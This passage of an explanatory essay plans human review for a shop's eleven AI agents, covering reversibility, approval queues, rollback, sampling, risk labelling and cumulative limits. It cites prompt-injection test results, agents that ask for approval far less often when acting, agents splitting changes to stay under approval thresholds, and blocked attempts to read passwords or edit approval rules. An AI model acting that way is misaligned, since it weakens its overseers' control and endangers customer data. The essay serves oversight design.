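The shop could combine several of these. Reversibility is a good starting point because engineers can test it. In Zhang and colleagues' simulation, ignoring it also roughly doubled the share of tasks with serious harm. An agent's record can justify lighter review of reversible work, but a good record wouldn't help the shop recover lost customer data.

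### A day at the shop

Suppose the engineer has five hours a day for review. The shop plans to use only four, because queues grow steeply when a reviewer is almost fully busy. Its eleven agents take 5,500 actions a day, 275 of them outside a sandbox.

| Treatment | Actions | Number | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Attempts to read production passwords, delete backups or edit the approval rules | 5 | 2, afterwards | 10 |
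| Approved first | Pull requests that change code | 5 | 30 | 150 |
| Approved first | Production release | 1 | 20 | 20 |
| Approved first | Scripts that change customer data | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Sampled afterwards | Documentation merges, staging deployments and other reversible actions | 20 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Only logged | 242 more of those reversible actions, and 5,225 in sandboxes | 5,467 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 5,500 | | 240 |

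The engineer reviews only eight actions before they take effect, so review coverage is about 0.15%, but those eight include every action that can change the live shop. The engineer also looks at the blocked attempts, because they may show that an agent is stuck or has misunderstood its task.

This plan works only if irreversible actions are rare. At the rate in Anthropic's sample of tool calls, the shop would have 44 a day, and approving them at five minutes each would push the total well past five hours. If many were customer emails, agents could draft them and a person could send them in batches. Otherwise, the shop would need to use fewer agents.

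The engineer also has to decide which request to answer first. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, Wang, Liu and Wang (2026) studied a related problem, in which several agents need missing information from one person. They proved that no ranking that considers each agent separately is always best, because answering one question delays all the others. In simulations, a method that estimated how much the tasks in each pair delayed each other cut costs by an average of 18–31% compared with three common rules for when to ask. They also found that an agent with other work to do can benefit from asking earlier. The shop's release agent could submit the address script in the morning and work on staging until the engineer has read it.

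### Alternatives when people can undo a mistake

Making an action easier to undo reduces L, which may mean it no longer has to wait.

With a gradual release, the shop gives a new version to a few customers first. If 1% of its 50,000 customers get new login code and monitoring catches a fault at that stage, the loss might fall from 6,000 minutes to 60. By the rule, review would then prevent less than a minute of expected loss. But a fault that affects one login in 1,000 has only a 39% chance of appearing if those 500 customers each log in once, and a fault that lets strangers into other people's accounts may leave the error graph looking normal. The 60-minute estimate applies only to faults that monitoring can detect, so login code should still get a review before its gradual release.

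An automatic rollback starts when errors exceed a set limit, without waiting for a person. It works best for software that doesn't change stored data. In eight of Waghmare and Sufi's experiments, a colleague edited a file after an agent did, and restoring the file's earlier contents erased the colleague's work every time. A method that tried to merge the changes kept the colleague's work in all eight cases, but in the four where both had edited the same line, it left the agent's edit for a person to resolve. The shop has the same problem if a customer corrects an address after the script runs and a rollback then restores the old one.

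According to Waghmare and Sufi, an earlier state can be restored exactly only if someone saved all of it, whoever is responsible for the action can restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. The system that Eisenach and colleagues describe helps meet the first condition by saving a file's old contents before a file tool overwrites it. But the third condition can still fail. If an agent changes delivery addresses in a database and a courier prints labels from them and ships the parcels, restoring the database won't bring the parcels back.

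Delayed deletion hides data at once but erases it later. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to clean up a folder. Moving a generated image to the bin, where the user can restore it for 30 days, is a reasonable way to do this, but permanently deleting it may not be. The delay has to be long enough for people to notice a mistake. Railway's 48-hour delay could run out over a weekend, before anyone at a small company returns to work.

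Random sampling can find recurring faults while they are still easy to fix, but it can't undo anything. By the audit formula, the shop's 20 checks a day would almost certainly find, within a week, a fault that affects 5% of the sampled group, but they would have only about an 8% chance of including one particular bad action. The results also help the shop estimate p, and the engineer can estimate q by planting faults among the actions that wait for approval.

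### Who decides which actions are risky?

All this depends on putting each action in the right group. If somebody labels the address script "routine formatting", the engineer never sees it, however good the approval process is.

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools that agents can use. For 481 of them, they compared the labels with hints supplied with the tools, such as whether a tool only reads data. A policy based on the hints would have let agents use 20 tools without the approval their labels required, and would have required approval for 41 tools whose labels didn't. The labels are also uncertain. When Sufi rated 148 of the tools with AI help, only 75 ratings matched the existing labels, and most of the others were stricter.

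A tool's name is also a poor guide, because the tool's effect can depend on how the agent uses it. For example, a database command that begins with "SELECT" normally reads data, but it can call a function that changes something. Waghmare and Sufi therefore also check the details of each request, and treat anything they can't classify as irreversible. This will cause some unnecessary interruptions, but the team can use each one to find a missing rule.

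People disagree about borderline cases. Three computer science students labelled Pochampally's 156 scenarios, choosing whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for information or refuse. All three agreed on only about half of the scenarios.

An agent that decides when to ask may also ask too rarely. All ten models that Pochampally tested asked less often when carrying out a task than when judging a proposed action. One asked in 47.5% of cases when judging and 4.2% when acting. The two tests differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. When a written policy determined the answer, the three models tested scored at least 97%. The shop should therefore write specific rules, such as "any script that changes customer data waits", and have the release service enforce them.

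Even a specific rule can fail if the facts it relies on are wrong. Kang acknowledges that incorrect information can cause a misclassification if the system is confident in it. The shop can reduce this risk by running a script on a copy of the database and checking what it does, instead of trusting the agent's description.

### Small steps that add up

Suppose the shop requires approval only for scripts that change more than 100 customers' addresses. An agent that updates 100 at a time could change all 50,000 in 500 runs without needing approval. It might split the work this way simply to make each run more reliable.

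*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to restart a service, but restarts it so often that nobody can use it. The paper's defence keeps running totals of the agent's actions for each task. It blocks actions that would exceed a limit set by the user, such as three emails. It also compares the totals with those from earlier harmless tasks of the same kind, and prompts the agent to reconsider when a total is unusually high.

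In tests with malicious instructions hidden in the material agents read, this reduced the attack success rate from 38.7% to 16.5% on the hardest of four benchmarks, and to at most 1.4% on the others. These tests don't measure how well it prevents accidental build-up. Each limit based on past behaviour also rises by half after the agent exceeds it, so for customer data the shop needs a fixed limit that stops the work until a person responds. Du and colleagues note that their system could pass such cases to the user.

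Zhang and colleagues found that serious harm occurred in 11.8% of tasks with a running risk budget, compared with 7.0% with their ordinary method. Once the budget ran out, the system used its checks on low-risk actions late in the task. But their simulation treats each action's harm separately, so it doesn't test the main reason for a cumulative limit, which is that some actions become dangerous only in combination.

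Some combinations involve different kinds of action. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) describes one agent reading sensitive data and another later writing it into a different application. At the shop, a testing agent could copy a customer's phone number from a log into its test results, and a writing agent could then paste those results into a public bug report.

Waghmare and Sufi propose that once an agent has read data, any action that could send data outside should need approval unless the destination is on an approved list. They applied this rule to recorded agent runs, including 29 in which they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The rule would have stopped all 29 actions, compared with 18 for a rule that only distinguished reading from writing. The other 11 were caught because the rule treats visits to web pages as a possible way to leak data. It added only nine approval requests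 across 1,209 harmless runs.

When several agents share a database, the limit on changes made without approval should apply to their combined total. If each of the shop's eleven agents may change 100 addresses a day without approval, together they can change 1,100. The release service should instead count all agents' changes to the customer database and, once the day's total reaches 100, hold further changes until the engineer approves them.
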